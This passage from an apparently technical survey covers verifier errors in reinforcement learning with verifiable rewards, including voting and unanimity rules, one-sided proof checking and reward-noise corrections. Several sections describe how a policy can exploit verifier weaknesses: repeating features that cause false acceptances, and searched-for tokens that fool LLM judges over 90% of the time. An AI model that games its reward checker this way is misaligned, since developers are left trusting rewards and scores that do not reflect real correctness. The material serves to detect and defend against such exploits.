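The top row shows why a fixed ratio is risky. On hard questions, using one would make the verifier reject almost four in five right answers, leaving most groups with no accepted answer.

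The costs change during training. When the policy is weak, a false rejection may remove the only right answer in a group, so the policy learns nothing from that question. When the policy is strong, a false rejection more often causes an unwanted update in a group of right answers. The cost of a false acceptance rises if the policy can repeat the feature that caused it. A developer who sees such a feature becoming more common should raise C_FA, even if the verifier's average error rates have hardly changed.

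A verifier can also defer to a better but more expensive check, if one is available. Suppose that C_FA is 4, C_FR is 1 and the better check costs 0.4 per answer. Accepting is better than checking if p is above 0.9, and rejecting is better than checking if p is below 0.4, so only the answers in between are worth checking. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy generally has two such thresholds. The verifier is most useful when its probabilities are accurate and mostly close to 0 or 1, so that few answers need the better check. The paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts its decisions as answers arrive and controls both error rates without assumptions about the questions or either model.

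### Combining verifiers

Many developers combine verifiers instead of moving a threshold. In the usual design for mathematics, a model rechecks whatever a rule-based checker rejects, so an answer passes if either accepts it. Suppose that the rules accept 80% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and that the model accepts 90% of the right answers it sees and 10% of the wrong ones. The combined rates are:

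right answers accepted = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 98%

wrong answers accepted = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 10.9%

False rejections fall from 20% to 2%, but the combination accepts nearly every wrong answer that the model accepts. J rises from 0.79 to 0.87. If only 10% of the policy's answers are right, precision falls from 90% to 50%. The combination is then better by J but worse by precision, and the right choice depends on whether the policy can learn to trigger the model's errors.

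Requiring several verifiers to agree has the opposite effect. The next table shows the result of combining three verdicts, with independent errors, from a lenient verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Rule for three verdicts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict only | 95% | 40% | 0.55 |
| Accept if any accepts | 99.99% | 78% | 0.22 |
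| Accept if two accept | 99% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Accept if all three accept | 86% | 6% | 0.79 |

Unanimity works well here because the single verifier is lenient. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers, 0.40, shrinks quickly when multiplied by itself, while its rate for right answers, 0.95, shrinks slowly. With a harsh verifier that accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, requiring unanimity would reduce the share of right answers accepted to 22%.

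Requiring every verifier to accept an answer helps less when the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose that 20% of wrong answers fool all three verifiers, and each verifier independently accepts a quarter of the rest. Each then accepts 40% of wrong answers, but all three together accept 21%, instead of the 6% expected if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried only about as much information as two independent votes. Shared mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation, because the wrong answers that fool every verifier are the only ones that still earn a reward. Jain and colleagues used a less strict version of the unanimity rule, the minority veto, on comments about student programs.

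### Unanimous and one-sided proof checking

Several systems from 2026 apply these ideas to mathematical proofs, where a single bad step can invalidate an otherwise sound proof. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* rejects a proof as soon as any verifier finds a convincing mistake, and splits long proofs into smaller parts to search more efficiently.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model checks each module separately, then decides whether the problems it found are serious. The process runs k times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it, so more runs can only add rejections. If the runs were independent and each rejected 5% of valid proofs, eight runs would reject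 34% of them.

The researchers compared this method with an ordinary judging prompt, combining eight runs of each in the same way. On 200 proofs of competition problems, both found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the new method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later disclosed, the new method found many more errors than the ordinary prompt.

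These results are easy to misread because Barkallah and colleagues call a proof with an error the "positive" case, so their recall is the share of errors found and their false positives are false rejections. Most work on rewards treats a correct answer as the positive case, which gives these terms the opposite meaning.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use the more common definition, with a valid proof as the positive case, and have the opposite priority. They limit how many valid proofs the verifier may reject, then have it reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. They consider research in which valid proofs are rare and human experts review every proof that passes, so a false acceptance takes up some of an expert's time, but a false rejection may lose a discovery.

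OSVerify separates finding a possible error from judging it. One step divides a proof into smaller and smaller parts and proposes errors in each. Another classifies each proposed error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system estimates the probability that each proposed error is serious and rejects the proof if the highest of these probabilities reaches a threshold. Judging a specific error was easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model ranked a random pair in the right order 90% of the time when judging errors, compared with 68% when judging proofs.

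The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected with the open model gpt-oss-120b, at three limits on false rejection. "Voting" means judging the whole proof repeatedly and rejecting it if enough verdicts are negative.

| Problems | Method | Limit 0% | Limit 5% | Limit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | Voting | 0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Putnam competition | OSVerify | 0% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
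| Putnam competition | OSVerify, trained to judge errors | 85.8% | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| Research level | Voting | 29.5% | 35.9% | 48.8% |
| Research level | OSVerify | 50.4% | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| Research level | OSVerify, trained to judge errors | 57.8% | 62.3% | 62.7% |

Adding more votes soon stopped helping, since repeated votes only measure more precisely how likely the model is to accept a proof. Compared with voting, OSVerify cut the number of invalid proofs that experts would have to review by 46% on average, or 57% with the extra training. These figures use the threshold that worked best on the test set. A developer would have to choose the threshold using other proofs, and might then exceed the limit.

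The number of proofs that experts must read for each valid one they receive is

1 + [(1 − θ) × F] / (θ × H)

where θ is the share of proofs that are valid, and H and F are the shares of valid and invalid proofs that pass. If 5% of proofs are valid and the verifier rejects 5% of those, the Putnam results imply about 13 proofs with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained version. In RLVR, nobody reads the accepted answers before the update, so a low limit on false rejection is harder to justify there.

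### Correcting for known error rates

A developer can also leave the verdicts unchanged and change how the training algorithm uses them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections for random errors.

The backward correction needs both error rates. It adjusts the rewards so that, on average, they equal the rewards of a perfect verifier. The Rogan–Gladen formula for correcting a test score does this if a developer applies it to each reward r:

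corrected reward = (r − F) / J

A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.75. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 1.07, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.20) / 0.75, or −0.27. With these rewards, right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. However, dividing by J magnifies random variation. If J were 0.1, the two corrected rewards would be 10 apart.

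The forward correction needs only the false-rejection rate, and aims for an update in the right direction instead of the right size. A simple weighting shows why one rate can be enough. Let e be the false-rejection rate, and give each accepted answer a weight of e and each rejected answer a weight of e − 1. Right answers then average

(1 − e) × e + e × (e − 1) = 0

and wrong answers average −J, whatever the false-acceptance rate is. A perfect verifier that scored right answers 0 and wrong ones −1 would push the policy in the same direction. Because nothing is divided by J, the weights stay small when J is small, and Cai and colleagues found this correction more stable when errors were frequent.

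Both corrections have to come after GRPO standardises the rewards within a group. Subtracting a constant from every reward, or dividing every reward by the same number, doesn't change the standardised values, so a correction made earlier would have no effect.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-rejection rate during training by sending some of the rules' rejections (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi) to a small language model. If that model is lenient, the estimate will be too high. In a test where the rules wrongly rejected certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over rule-based rewards was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code with real reward models, whose error rates the researchers estimated from labelled answers.

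Both corrections assume random errors, which is probably why the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's incorrect answer keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false acceptances that a policy can exploit. An average rate would describe such errors poorly, since a verifier might accept 1% of wrong answers overall but every wrong answer that contains a certain word.

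### Testing a verifier before and during training

A developer can look for such words before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes fuzzing, which generates many altered answers and runs each through both the verifier under test and a stricter one. Any answer that only the verifier under test accepts is a possible exploit. In one test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text, but the response did not present it as a final answer. These are false acceptances only if the task requires a marked final answer.

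A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 right ones, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. Another program accepted none of 80 faulty instructions to software tools because it could not parse any of them. So a false-acceptance rate of zero is informative only alongside the share of answers the verifier can parse and the share of right answers it accepts.

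Testing a judge with hand-written alterations finds only the weaknesses that somebody thought of. Gupta and Joshi describe a search of a judge's own likely outputs for text that would fool it. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, the search found tokens that produced false-acceptance rates above 90%, though more realistic additions to answers worked less often. Retraining the judge on these tokens cut the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without retraining. Yet a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. A developer should therefore repeat the search after each repair, including when the judge was retrained on fragments, as in Zhao and colleagues' work.

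Developers can also take test cases from the untrained policy's outputs, which show which verifier errors the policy can already trigger. Zhang's audit of sample programs predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 in three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of these false acceptances. To test for false rejections, developers can use Xin's method of rewriting the reference answers without changing their meaning.

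Tests before training cannot replace measurements during it, because the policy's answers change. Egashira and colleagues found that a one-sided tolerance with fewer false acceptances at the start led to a worse policy than a two-sided one. At intervals, a developer should therefore give a trusted check random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. Suppose that the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and the trusted check finds that 20% of the accepted sample is wrong and 10% of the rejected sample is right. Scaling up gives:

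| | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 480 | 40 | 7.7% rejected |
| Wrong answers | 120 | 360 | 25% accepted |

J is then about 0.67. Sampling only accepted answers would give the precision but neither error rate. Random samples can also miss a new exploit. If the exploit appears in 1% of accepted answers, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example, so it is worth searching separately for words or formats that are quickly becoming more common.

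Gupta and Joshi propose that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, with the oracle reward beside the training reward. They also ask for the verifier's exact version and settings, results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, tests on more than one family of models, and a comparison run with random rewards. Without that comparison, a researcher might credit a faulty verifier with gains that the same model would have made with no information about correctness. In an earlier experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but they helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse.
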